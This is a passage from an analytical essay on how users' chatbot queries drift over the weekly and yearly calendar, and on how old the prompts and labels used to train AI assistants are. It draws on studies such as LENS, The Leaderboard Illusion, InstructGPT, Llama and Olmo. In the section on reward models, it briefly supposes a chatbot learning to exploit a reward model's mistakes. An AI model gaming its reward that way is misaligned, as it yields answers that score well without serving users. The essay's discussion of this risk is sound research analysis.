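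There is also little follow-up to compare. When the records ended in November 2025, at most two later groups of Claude 4 Sonnet users and one later group of Gemini 2.5 Pro users could have reached their fifth month. Some DeepSeek users left and came back after a month or more, which suggests that early departures are not always permanent.

All five researchers worked for OpenRouter or a16z, so they have a commercial interest in these conclusions. They advise staying flexible and using several models, which is also what OpenRouter sells, and they present early loyal users as a signal for investors to look for. This interest is a stronger reason to doubt their interpretation than to doubt their counts.

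OpenRouter's customers are unusual too, although the study describes them as a representative cross-section. English accounts for 83% of tokens, whereas most ChatGPT users mainly use another language. Role-play accounts for about 52% of the tokens sent to open-weight models on OpenRouter, while games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the year to mid-2025. The prompts that OpenRouter classifies by subject come from customers who agreed to share data for a discount. The study is useful evidence that people use different models for different tasks, but its percentages are a poor guide to how people use a consumer chatbot.

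### Weekends, dinner time and tax day

The query mix changes with the calendar. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, personal use made up around 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic doesn't change its models every weekend, so this difference counts as outside drift. It amounts to a total variation distance of nearly 0.15, roughly three quarters of the shift in ChatGPT's topics over a year, though the two measurements use different categories.

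At weekends, business letters, marketing texts and slide decks make up a smaller share of conversations with Claude, while medical questions, investment questions and requests for emotional support make up a larger one. A team that samples only from Monday to Friday for labelling will collect too few of the questions where a bad answer can do the most harm. The personal share can rise even if people send no more personal messages, since a 46% fall in all other conversations would raise it from 35% to 50%.

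Queries also vary by time of day. Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. local time as on average, while requests for news peaked at 7 a.m. and requests for sleep advice around 5 a.m. In winter, when it is noon in London, it is 7 a.m. in New York and 5:30 p.m. in Delhi. A developer who took one quick sample then would over-represent news requests from New York and recipe requests from Delhi.

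Tax questions had the sharpest peak. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, they were eight times as common as on the average day in May. They stayed about as high on 15 April and dropped sharply on the 16th. A new model trained on labels from that traffic would probably reach users months later, when few people were asking about tax. The labels could become useful again the following spring. For a topic like this, a sample from last April may be a better guide to next April than one from last month.

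### How one week can look like a trend

Before the June 2026 report, Anthropic based each report in this series on seven days of conversations. Each sample had the same mix of weekdays and weekends, so the weekly cycle does little to distort a comparison between two samples, but seven days are too few to average out a yearly cycle.

Suppose tax makes up 0.5% of conversations on an ordinary day, 4% on 14 and 15 April, and 1% on the other five days of that week. A sample from that deadline week will put tax at 1.9%, nearly four times its ordinary share. If the next sample comes from August, tax's share will appear to have fallen sharply.

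Coursework could mislead a company for longer. Suppose it makes up 18% of conversations every November, 12% every February and 8% every July. Its share will more than double between July and November, then fall by more than half by the following July. The company could easily attribute the rise to a better tutoring model and the fall to a rival, even though the yearly pattern hasn't changed.

The five samples that Anthropic had published by then all came from different months, so every comparison mixes a change of season with whatever else happened. Computing and mathematics' share of Claude.ai use fell by 4.6 percentage points between March 2025 and February 2026, but by only 2.2 points if the comparison starts in January, which is closer to the same time of year.

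Anthropic now samples continuously, so it can catch peaks that last two days and will eventually be able to compare the same weeks in different years. Until the data cover a second April, they can show that tax questions peaked in 2026, but not whether a better model has made people more willing to ask them. Developers could test this by comparing April peaks across years, or by randomly assigning people different models during the same week and counting their tax questions.

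### An experiment on how people adapt their prompts

Random assignment keeps the calendar, publicity and newcomers from distorting the comparison. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) used it in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* to test how people respond to a better image model. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. They analysed the 1,893 who submitted at least ten prompts, did not keep repeating themselves and completed a closing survey.

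Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a graphic design or a photograph of a building, and had up to 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing prompts. The model had no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants received $4, and those whose best image was in the top 20% received another $8.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions without revealing which:

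- DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI image model.
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to leave the user's prompt unchanged.
- DALL-E 3 with its normal settings, under which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. A second measure, designed to match human judgements of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

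People using DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were 24% longer, and this difference in length grew over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same proportion of words in both groups, so the longer prompts probably contained more description and not just padding. Participants with DALL-E 3 were also more likely to build on their previous prompt than to start again.

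Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from these two groups through both models to separate the model's contribution from that of the users. The table gives each combination's gain over DALL-E 2 running prompts written for DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by people using | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for DALL-E 3. A developer who had tested the new model only on the old prompts would have seen about half of the improvement that users got.

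The near-even split depends on changing the model first. Changing the prompts first adds only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2, an amount that chance could easily produce, and changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both orders are valid, but most of the new prompts' benefit requires a model that can follow them, so the 49% does not measure what better prompting would achieve alone.

The estimate is also imprecise. Assuming ordinary sampling error, the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for the prompts' contribution. The experiment is good evidence that adaptation helped, but adaptation could have accounted for much less or much more than half of the gain.

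Automatic rewriting did not replace this adaptation, and it erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (95% interval: 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. That made the rewriting poorly suited to a task that rewarded exact copying, but it might help someone who just wants an attractive picture. Rewriting also means that the prompt a user writes may differ from the one the image model receives, so a developer has to decide which version to label.

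People at every level of performance gained from adapting their prompts, with no significant difference between levels in how much they gained. Weaker performers benefited more from the better model itself.

### Would a better model always lead to longer prompts?

Jahani and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of effort. Let *c* be the image model's capability multiplied by the user's skill, and let *k* be the cost of each unit of effort. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−c × effort), so extra effort helps less and less. A user who weighs quality against cost will choose

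effort = ln(c/k) / c

According to the paper, this effort rises with the model's capability, but that holds only while effort is fairly burdensome, with *c*/*k* below about 2.72. If *k* is 0.4 and *c* doubles from 0.5 to 1, effort rises from 0.45 to 0.92 because careful prompting becomes worthwhile. If *k* is 0.1, the same improvement reduces effort from 3.2 to 2.3 because the user can get a good result with less work.

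In theory, a better model could therefore make prompts either longer or shorter. In the experiment, people wrote more. Someone using a 2026 model that works well with brief requests may write less, and labels for long, careful prompts would then match the traffic poorly. The experiment used models from 2023 and a single session with a median length of 22 minutes, so it cannot show whether people would also write more with current chatbots or after months of use.

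A more basic limit is that the task was fixed. Participants could describe their target image in different words, but they couldn't ask for a different image, switch to a tax question or use another company's product. The experiment can therefore show changes in wording but not in topic. It is still stronger evidence about wording than the contrast between InstructGPT's users and GPT-3's, because these participants did not choose their model.

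### The missing test of labels

In this one setting, there is good evidence for the third link in the loop, that changing the model changes how people word their queries. The strongest evidence that it also changes what they ask about is the jump in image requests after March 2025, but that followed the launch of a new capability with a new interface and enormous publicity. Labelling usually produces less visible improvements, such as health answers that leave out fewer warnings, and people may take months to notice them, if they notice at all. Ordinary labelling could therefore change the query mix far less than the image launches did.

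A direct test would need two models that differ only in the labels used to train them. A developer could train both from the same starting point, give one extra labels for tax questions, and randomly assign users to one or the other, keeping the price, interface and announcement the same. The developer would then compare the share of tax questions in each group's queries over the following months, preferably including a filing deadline.

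A large chatbot has enough users for such a test. If tax normally makes up 2% of queries and the developer counts one query per user, about 80,000 users in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.2%. The usual practice of assigning users to the new or old model would not be enough, because a new model also brings different training methods and often new features. The test would also miss newcomers, as any experiment among existing users does.

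## Training experiments on out-of-date prompts

Drift makes labels less useful only if a model trained on the old query mix gives worse answers to the new one. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found that small language models fine-tuned on older WildChat prompts answered later prompts slightly worse than models with up-to-date training data. Models trained on prompts from one group of users or one place did far worse on prompts from another, and the size of these gaps is hard to explain. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) got large gains by training on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers. They did not test whether newer prompts were more useful than older ones.

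### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum call their method LENS. They used about 479,000 English conversations from an early release of WildChat, which runs from April 2023 to May 2024, and kept the first prompt and first answer of each. They then trained models on one part of the data and tested them on another, in 192 pairings:

- **Time (64 pairings).** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts. They call these parts months, although a busy period fills a part sooner than a quiet one. Training data always came from earlier parts than the test prompts.
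- **User groups (56 pairings).** They sorted users, identified by IP address, by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. Eight groups had enough data.
- **Places (72 pairings).** They used nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

Each pairing also had a comparison model, which the paper calls an oracle. For groups and places, its training data came from the same group or place as the test prompts. For time, the data came from every period up to and including the test period. The test prompts were never in its training data. Both models in a pairing trained on the same number of examples, which was 5,000 for places and 10,000 otherwise.

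The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each of 27 training sets to produce 81 models. The 27 sets contain about 225,000 prompts. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts is higher because it counts each set again for every pairing and base model that used it. The researchers trained all the models to imitate answers that OpenAI's models had given in WildChat, so the study involved no human-written answers.

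In each pairing, the two models answered the same 100 test prompts. GPT-4o then read each prompt with both answers and chose the better answer or declared a tie. Its instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.

Seegmiller and Preum measured the difference between training and test prompts mainly with MAUVE, which other researchers had designed for judging machine-written text. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers from the base model's internal activations, so that similar prompts had similar lists. MAUVE groups these lists into clusters and calculates what share of each set of prompts falls into each cluster. It then mixes the two resulting distributions in different proportions, calculates how far each one diverges from each mixture, and combines these divergences into a score between 0 (almost no overlap) and 1 (the same distribution).

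MAUVE can detect differences in wording, length and format as well as topic. It also has a different scale from total variation distance, so a score of 0.54 does not mean that 46% of the prompts have changed.

### What the 73% loss means

| What differed between training and test | MAUVE | Lost to comparison model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
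| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The published rates leave 2% to 3% of comparisons without a result.)

The paper's summary reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three loss rates in the table. It does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, or that the models failed on 73% of prompts. A model loses a comparison whether its answer is useless or only slightly less detailed than the other one, and the study has no absolute measure of quality.

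In the time pairings, the model with older data lost 44% of the comparisons, only a little more than the 41% or so that each model would have lost if the two had been equally good, with the same number of ties. Among comparisons with a winner, the model with newer data won about 54%.

That gap is small but probably not due to chance in the choice of prompts. Even if the researchers reused the same 100 prompts for every test of a period, they had about 1,100 different prompts. With that many, chance would produce a seven-point gap between wins and losses less than once in a hundred tries. The older models also tended to lose more often as the time between the training and test periods grew and the prompts from the two periods became less alike.

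The design may understate how much old data hurts performance. In one test on period 7, for example, the older model was trained on data from periods 0 to 3, and the comparison model on data from periods 0 to 7. Half of the comparison model's data therefore came from the same periods as the older model's, and only an eighth came from period 7. The average overlap across all possible pairings of periods is also about half. This is similar to what happens when a developer keeps old labels and adds new ones. A developer who spent the whole budget on labelling the latest prompts might see a larger gain, or might get a worse model by neglecting all other prompts.

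### Better answers in the newer data

The newer training data may also have contained better answers. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) reports that six versions of OpenAI's models answered the prompts, with GPT-4 versions handling about 24% of conversations overall. The project suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 to save money. From January 2024, GPT-4 answered more conversations than GPT-3.5.

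A model trained on data up to autumn 2023 therefore learned mostly from GPT-3.5 answers, whereas one trained on data up to spring 2024 saw many more GPT-4 answers. The later model could have won more comparisons for that reason, even if users' questions had not changed. The results for individual pairings, which Seegmiller and Preum published with the paper, could help test this explanation. If better answers are the main cause, older models should lose most heavily when January 2024 falls between the two training cut-offs, and much less when an equal gap falls entirely within 2023.

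A cleaner experiment would have one model write new answers to all the training prompts. Any remaining advantage for the newer data would then have to come from the prompts.

### Why did models lose so badly across groups?

The user groups had more similar prompts than the time periods, yet models lost about twice as often across groups as across time. Besides MAUVE, Seegmiller and Preum compared shared wording, how typical the test prompts were of the training set, and how well a trained model could predict them. Averaged over the three base models, the user groups were closer together than the time periods on every measure. Losses between two places were also higher than the similarity of their prompts would suggest. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, equal to the average across time, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts.

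This is partly because the tests across groups and places used a starker contrast. In those tests, the comparison model was trained only on data from the test group, and the other model was trained on none of that group's data. In the tests across time, the two training sets overlapped heavily.

Better answers in some groups' data might explain individual pairings, but they cannot explain the average. Suppose early users mostly chose GPT-4 and late users mostly chose GPT-3.5. The early-user model might then beat the late-user model on everyone's prompts, including those of late users, where the early-user model is the outsider. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions, so the outsider's wins and losses would roughly cancel. Instead, the outsider lost in both directions, so the explanation must be something that a group's training and test data share.

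Repeated templates are one candidate. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats, but a template with a different message pasted into it counts as a new prompt. When they read 90 pairs of prompts, they found several versions of one request for a very short reply to a message, all from high-volume users. A model trained on many versions of that request would have an advantage on the next one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, removed near-duplicates from nearly the same collection of English conversations and lost about 20% of them. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes a similar process that cut WildChat in all languages from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. (The worst bursts of automated traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson found came later, after the LENS data ended.)

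Prolific users could have the same effect without a fixed template. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), 2% of users wrote more than 80% of the conversations in a sample of WildChat fiction. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%. A few such users could supply much of the data for one city or state.

The examples in the LENS paper are consistent with this. Two of its Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two of its Pennsylvania prompts ask for a script about college sport. Seegmiller and Preum interpret regional differences as partly cultural, but these prompts could easily come from one person in each state. Naous and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all of each user's conversations in either the training data or the test data. LENS does not separate users this way within its groups and places.

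Even so, repetition would have to be very common to explain the results by itself. Suppose a model loses on every repeated prompt but wins on 37% of the others, as the older models did across time. For its overall win rate to fall to 2%, about 95% of the test prompts would have to be repeats. That seems implausible for users who send few prompts and whose requests Seegmiller and Preum describe as varied.

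A win rate of 1% or 2% would also be surprising for two copies of the same base model with a modest amount of extra training. InstructGPT could handle code with very little of it in its training data, so it would be odd if a copy trained on prompts from Michigan almost never beat the other copy on prompts from New York.

A fault in the training or judging is therefore worth ruling out. Language models sometimes favour an answer because they read it first or second. GPT-4o's instructions warned against this, but the paper does not say whether the researchers swapped the order of the answers. A preference for one position could have affected the time results too, but it could not easily produce 87% losses on one axis and 44% on another unless the order differed between the two axes.

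The most useful check would be to train two models on separate random samples from the same group and compare them on that group's prompts. The models should win about equally often, and if one wins far more often, something is wrong with the procedure. Seegmiller and Preum ran this kind of baseline for MAUVE but not for the comparisons between models. Their public repository lists its code only as "TBD", which makes the procedure harder for others to check.

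*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks age, instead compares each model with its own performance on familiar periods. It sets aside 30% of every time period before training, tests a model on the reserved data from periods the model trained on, then on later periods, and treats the difference as decay. For chatbots, this would need a grading scale that means the same thing for easy and hard prompts. Otherwise a run of harder questions would look like a decline in the model.

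The time result in LENS is the most useful for labelling, because its size is plausible and the comparison resembles what developers do. The group and place results are too extreme to estimate how much harm a composition effect would do.

### Training on Chatbot Arena prompts

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one. Developers care about the resulting rankings, and those who connect their models to the site can keep the prompts those models receive. Singh and colleagues studied how much this data could help a developer do well on the site.

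They fine-tuned one of Cohere's 7-billion-parameter base models three times, for the same number of steps, on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. The rest of each mixture came from Cohere's own training examples, which cover instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

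| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26.4 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from 30% to 70% added only 7.2 points. If labels for a particular product behave the same way, having some examples of its questions matters much more than matching their exact share.

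The experiment did not isolate the effect of the prompts, because replacing Cohere's data with Arena data may also have changed the answers the model learned to imitate, including their length and style. GPT-4o could have preferred the new style on almost any question.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a small, static test judged by a language model, while Chatbot Arena uses human votes on new prompts. LMArena therefore says the experiment provides no evidence of a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. This is correct, and the published abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the gain to ArenaHard.

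Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings of models have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. This makes it a reasonable proxy for models in general, but less so for models trained specifically on Arena data, because that training could raise their ArenaHard scores without improving their rankings on the site. The operators' reply doesn't include a training experiment, so the size of the gain on live votes remains unknown. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the operators are defending their own product.

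### Fresh prompts or a familiar test

Singh and colleagues infer that a large sample of last month's prompts would help a developer do much better next month. They base this partly on how often prompts repeat. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, removing repeats cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

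Those repeats give a developer a small advantage even if the model learns nothing that helps with other prompts. But they are probably too rare to explain a 26-point gain on ArenaHard. If 9% of the test prompts had near-copies in the training data and the model went from losing all of them to winning all of them, its win rate would rise by 9 points. The true overlap with ArenaHard could be higher, because a training set can cover many months.

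Singh and colleagues also found that the site's prompts had changed. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so the total variation distance between the two months' prompts was at least 0.196. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a ranking for Chinese prompts, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The public data used for this analysis ends in August 2024, so the later figures seem to come only from comparisons involving Cohere's models. This matters little if the site chose models without regard to the prompt's language.

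Such a large change in languages could make old Arena data less useful, but the training experiment cannot show whether it did. The researchers varied the amount of Arena data across the three models but did not compare old data with new. Scores on ArenaHard's fixed English prompts would also not reflect any benefit from recent examples in Russian.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on developers who test many versions of a model, Arena's operators argue that a version chosen for a lucky score will lose its advantage as new questions arrive. This is convincing for lucky scores, but it doesn't apply to a model that has learned what Arena's visitors typically ask and prefer, because next month's visitors may have similar tastes. The operators also say that any substantial rise in a model's score must come from a real improvement, but an improvement for Arena's visitors may do little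 for a company's own customers.

The flat MMLU scores do not show whether the gains would extend to other users. Multiple-choice exams test knowledge, and a model could become much better at writing emails without answering more exam questions correctly.

To separate these effects, a developer could train one model on old Arena prompts, another on recent ones and a third on no Arena prompts, using the same model to write all the training answers. The developer would test all three on later prompts from Arena and from a different chatbot, after removing near-copies of training prompts. If the model trained on recent prompts did better than the one trained on old prompts, the difference would measure how much recent prompts help. If both did better than the third model only on Arena prompts, that would suggest they had adapted to Arena specifically.

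### Do reward models go out of date?

LENS and the Arena experiment mainly concern training on answers. Much human labelling is instead used to train reward models, and evidence on how well these handle later prompts is harder to find. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models across datasets rather than over time, using human or automated preferences, some about helpfulness and some about avoiding harm. Such datasets can differ in their labellers and instructions as well as their prompts, so a drop in accuracy between them would be weak evidence about the effect of out-of-date prompts.

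Reward models could go out of date more slowly than written answers, because people may dislike vague or invented claims whatever the topic. They could also do more damage when they fail. If a developer trains a chatbot on this month's prompts with a reward model built from last year's comparisons, the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes on new kinds of question.

Researchers could test this with dated votes from Chatbot Arena by training a reward model on votes up to a certain month and measuring how often it correctly predicts the votes in each later month. One public Arena dataset has about 106,000 votes from June to August 2024, which is enough for a trial, though three months may be too short for much drift. The mix of competing models would also change, and close contests are harder to predict, so the researchers would need to compare months using similarly difficult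 pairs of answers.

### From small models to frontier assistants

The LENS models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Seegmiller and Preum trained them for one pass through the data with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of weights added to the model. The companies behind leading assistants train much larger models on many kinds of data, collected over years. If drift does harm mainly when some kinds of question have few or no examples, as Hardt's analysis suggests, it should harm the small models more.

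In LENS, the larger model lost about as often as the smaller one in comparisons across time (45.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B). But the larger model was also compared with a larger model. Even if both answered nearly every prompt well, GPT-4o could still prefer the one with newer data just as often, based on smaller differences. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the harm to users shrinks as models grow.

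WildChat contains some evidence that a broadly trained model can handle prompts written after its training. A version of GPT-3.5 dated June 2023 answered about 46% of the dataset's conversations. The model had finished training before it received those prompts, yet Seegmiller and Preum considered its answers good enough for other models to imitate. More recent training data might have improved the answers, but the model was usable without it.

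Small models trained on such answers remain well behind the models that wrote them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on WildChat data up to July 2023 and scored it on MT-bench, a set of test conversations graded by GPT-4. The model averaged 6.35, compared with 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. A few thousand well-chosen examples may help a model with that much room to improve far more than they would help an assistant that already answers most questions well.

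LENS is more relevant to the specialised models that Seegmiller and Preum emphasise, such as small customer-service or medical chatbots with one group of users. A company that trains such a model on its first few thousand conversations has little other data to rely on when different customers arrive.

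## What developers' own documents show about labelling and delay

OpenAI completed the loop at least once while building InstructGPT. Labellers wrote prompts to train the first version, users gave that version their own instructions, and OpenAI labelled those instructions to train the next one. Later documents from Meta, Ai2 and OpenAI describe labelling that follows user queries less closely. Developers often collect new labels because their model's answers have changed, or because they want the model to do something few users have asked for yet.

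### InstructGPT's first cycle

Ouyang and colleagues put the first InstructGPT model into beta in early 2021. Most of their later prompts came from customers who tried the early models in the Playground, a web page for testing OpenAI's models by hand. Whenever someone switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI warned them that it might train on their prompts. The team didn't use prompts from customers' finished products, because informed consent was harder to get.

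Users supplied only 11% of the prompts used to collect written answers, but 80% of those used to collect rankings and all of those used in the last stage, which needed no labels. Among the prompts for written answers, contractors' prompts averaged 437 tokens and users' prompts 153, probably because many of the contractors' prompts contained worked examples. The contractors' prompts also got much shorter answers, averaging 38 tokens against 88. A developer who invents prompts to make up for missing traffic could therefore cover the right topics but still train on exchanges that differ in form from real ones.

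Labellers sorted the users' prompts for ranking into ten uses:

| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story or an advertisement |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
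| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Continue an unfinished sentence |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Answer from a list of facts |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

These shares come from a filtered sample of the traffic. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening and kept at most about 200 from any one customer. Suppose one company sends 2,000 requests for advertisements and 100 other customers send 20 requests each. The company accounts for half the traffic but only 9% of the prompts left after the cap. The cap is a sensible way to stop one customer from dominating, but it makes the labelled mix differ from the traffic even on the day of sampling.

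The customers also differed from ChatGPT's later users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, and only about 5,200 customers supplied the prompts for the last stage. About 96% of the training data was in English, whereas over half of ChatGPT's users now mainly use another language. Generation alone had nearly twice the 24% share that all writing had in ChatGPT by mid-2025, although the two lists define their categories differently. Much of that gap probably exists because customers testing a programming interface want different things from people with a free chat app.

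Users' prompts were at most about 14 months old when the paper appeared in March 2022. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training, so the test showed whether the model worked for new people, but not whether it worked for later questions.

### New comparisons for new answers

Meta collected new labels every week while training Llama 2, but not in response to drift in users' questions. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 27,540 written answers, none of which used data from Meta's users, and more than 1.4 million comparisons. For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model.

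Meta needed new comparisons because each version of its chatbot answered differently from the last. A reward model learns to score the kinds of answer that labellers have compared, and its accuracy can fall quickly on other kinds. Suppose an early chatbot gives short answers about getting a rental deposit back, some right and some wrong. Labellers' choices teach the reward model to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A later version writes long, polished answers that contain one false sentence. The old comparisons include no answers like these, so the reward model may score them highly, even though the question is the same.

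The remedy is to compare the latest answers, and the old prompts will do. If users have moved on from deposits to visas, however, more comparisons of answers about deposits won't help much. The developer then needs new prompts as well. Meta's weekly batches are therefore good evidence that comparisons go out of date when answers change, and very weak evidence about drift. (They aren't a perfectly clean case, because labellers may have tried harder questions as the chatbot improved.)

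Older data kept some of its value. Meta added public comparisons of other models' answers to its reward models' training data and saw no harm from them. When it discarded old answers and trained the third version of the chatbot only on answers sampled from the second, the chatbot got worse at writing rhymes. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions and reported considerable improvement, but gave no figures.

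For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of labelling and training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on every comparison available in each round. For direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, it used mainly the latest batches. An older comparison could therefore still be useful for training the reward model when it was too old for direct preference optimisation.

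Meta also asked its labellers for more complex prompts after each round, to find areas where the improved model was still weak. The prompts therefore became harder between the first round and the sixth because Meta changed its instructions as the model improved, and users played no part in the change. Someone comparing the two rounds might mistake it for drift in what people wanted.

Llama 3's labels came in two different mixes, so there is no single mix to compare with users' queries. General English made up 82% of the comparisons between answers but 53% of the example answers used for training, while reasoning and tool use together made up 6% of the comparisons and 21% of the examples. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.32, or 0.23 if exam-like questions count as general English. Both figures exceed the 0.19 shift in ChatGPT's topics over a year. Meta adjusted the mix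 of example answers in each round to improve results on a wide range of benchmarks. If those benchmarks contained old kinds of question, the mix would have shifted toward them.

### How old the prompts are in open training data

Ai2, a research institute, publishes its models' training data, so readers can work out how old some real queries were when a model was released. *Tulu 3* (2024) trained models on example answers to 939,344 prompts, including 100,000 from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reused WildChat prompts from Tülu 3 and added others. The training data for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, included about 83,000 WildChat prompts, or 3.7% of its examples. The data for the Instruct version, which answers directly, included 302,406, or about 14%. That count appears in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which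 reused the Instruct data to train other models.

WildChat's early release runs from 9 April 2023 to 30 April 2024, according to Ai2. The later release, which Hicke and Tomlinson analysed, runs to 31 July 2025. *Olmo 3* credits the 2024 WildChat paper, which could refer to either release, so the table gives two ages where the choice matters. The table also includes the dataset from *WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025), which is assumed to use the early release.

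| Training data | Published | Source of prompts | Newest prompts | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | Nov 2024 | WildChat | Apr 2024 | 6 months |
| *Tulu 3* | Nov 2024 | No Robots, written by paid workers | 2023 | 10 months |
| Feuer and Hegde | 2025 | WildChat | Apr 2024 | 8 months |
| *Olmo 3*, prompts shared with Tülu 3 | Dec 2025 | WildChat | Apr 2024 | 19 months |
| *Olmo 3*, other prompts | Dec 2025 | WildChat | Apr 2024 or Jul 2025 | 19 or 4 months |
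| *Alignment Pretraining* | Jan 2026 | WildChat, through Olmo 3 | Apr 2024 or Jul 2025 | 20 or 5 months |

Most of the prompts are older than these minimums. If Tülu 3's WildChat prompts were spread evenly over the collection period, their average age would have been about 13 months in November 2024 and about 26 months when Olmo 3 reused them. The true averages are probably a little lower, because Tülu 3 includes only conversations that GPT-4 had answered, and GPT-4 did not handle most of WildChat's traffic until January 2024. Prompts also keep ageing after a release, because people keep using models they have downloaded.

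The answers can be much newer than the questions. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to write new answers to the WildChat prompts. Feuer and Hegde collected answers to WildChat prompts from more than 50 models, and the training mix they built outperformed Tülu 3's with 40% as many examples. This is encouraging for reusing old prompts, but the two mixes differed in more than their answers, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to newer answers.

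Ai2 also measured what WildChat contributed to Olmo 3 Think. It trained a model on a base of 100,000 examples, then added up to 100,000 more from one source at a time. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to a fixed set of chat prompts, the model trained on the base alone scored 19.0. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant, a volunteer-made collection, raised the score to 38.5. So questions from 2023 and 2024 were still useful to a model released in late 2025.

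But real questions may not have been essential. Adding model-written prompts that used the voices of made-up people and gave exact instructions to follow raised the score to 34.2, a gain 78% as large as the one from WildChat and OpenAssistant. A fixed benchmark also doesn't measure how well a model matches what people ask today, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fresh prompts would have worked even better. The LENS study separately tested trained models on later prompts and found only a small penalty for older data.

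Ai2 sorted its data using the topic categories that Chatterji and colleagues had developed for ChatGPT traffic. It then removed some or all of the WildChat requests that did not suit its model, such as requests for images and excessive greetings. The researchers thought the model behaved better afterwards, based on test prompts they had written by hand. Copying the query mix would have been a mistake here because Olmo 3 Think cannot make images.

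### Labelling for abilities that developers plan

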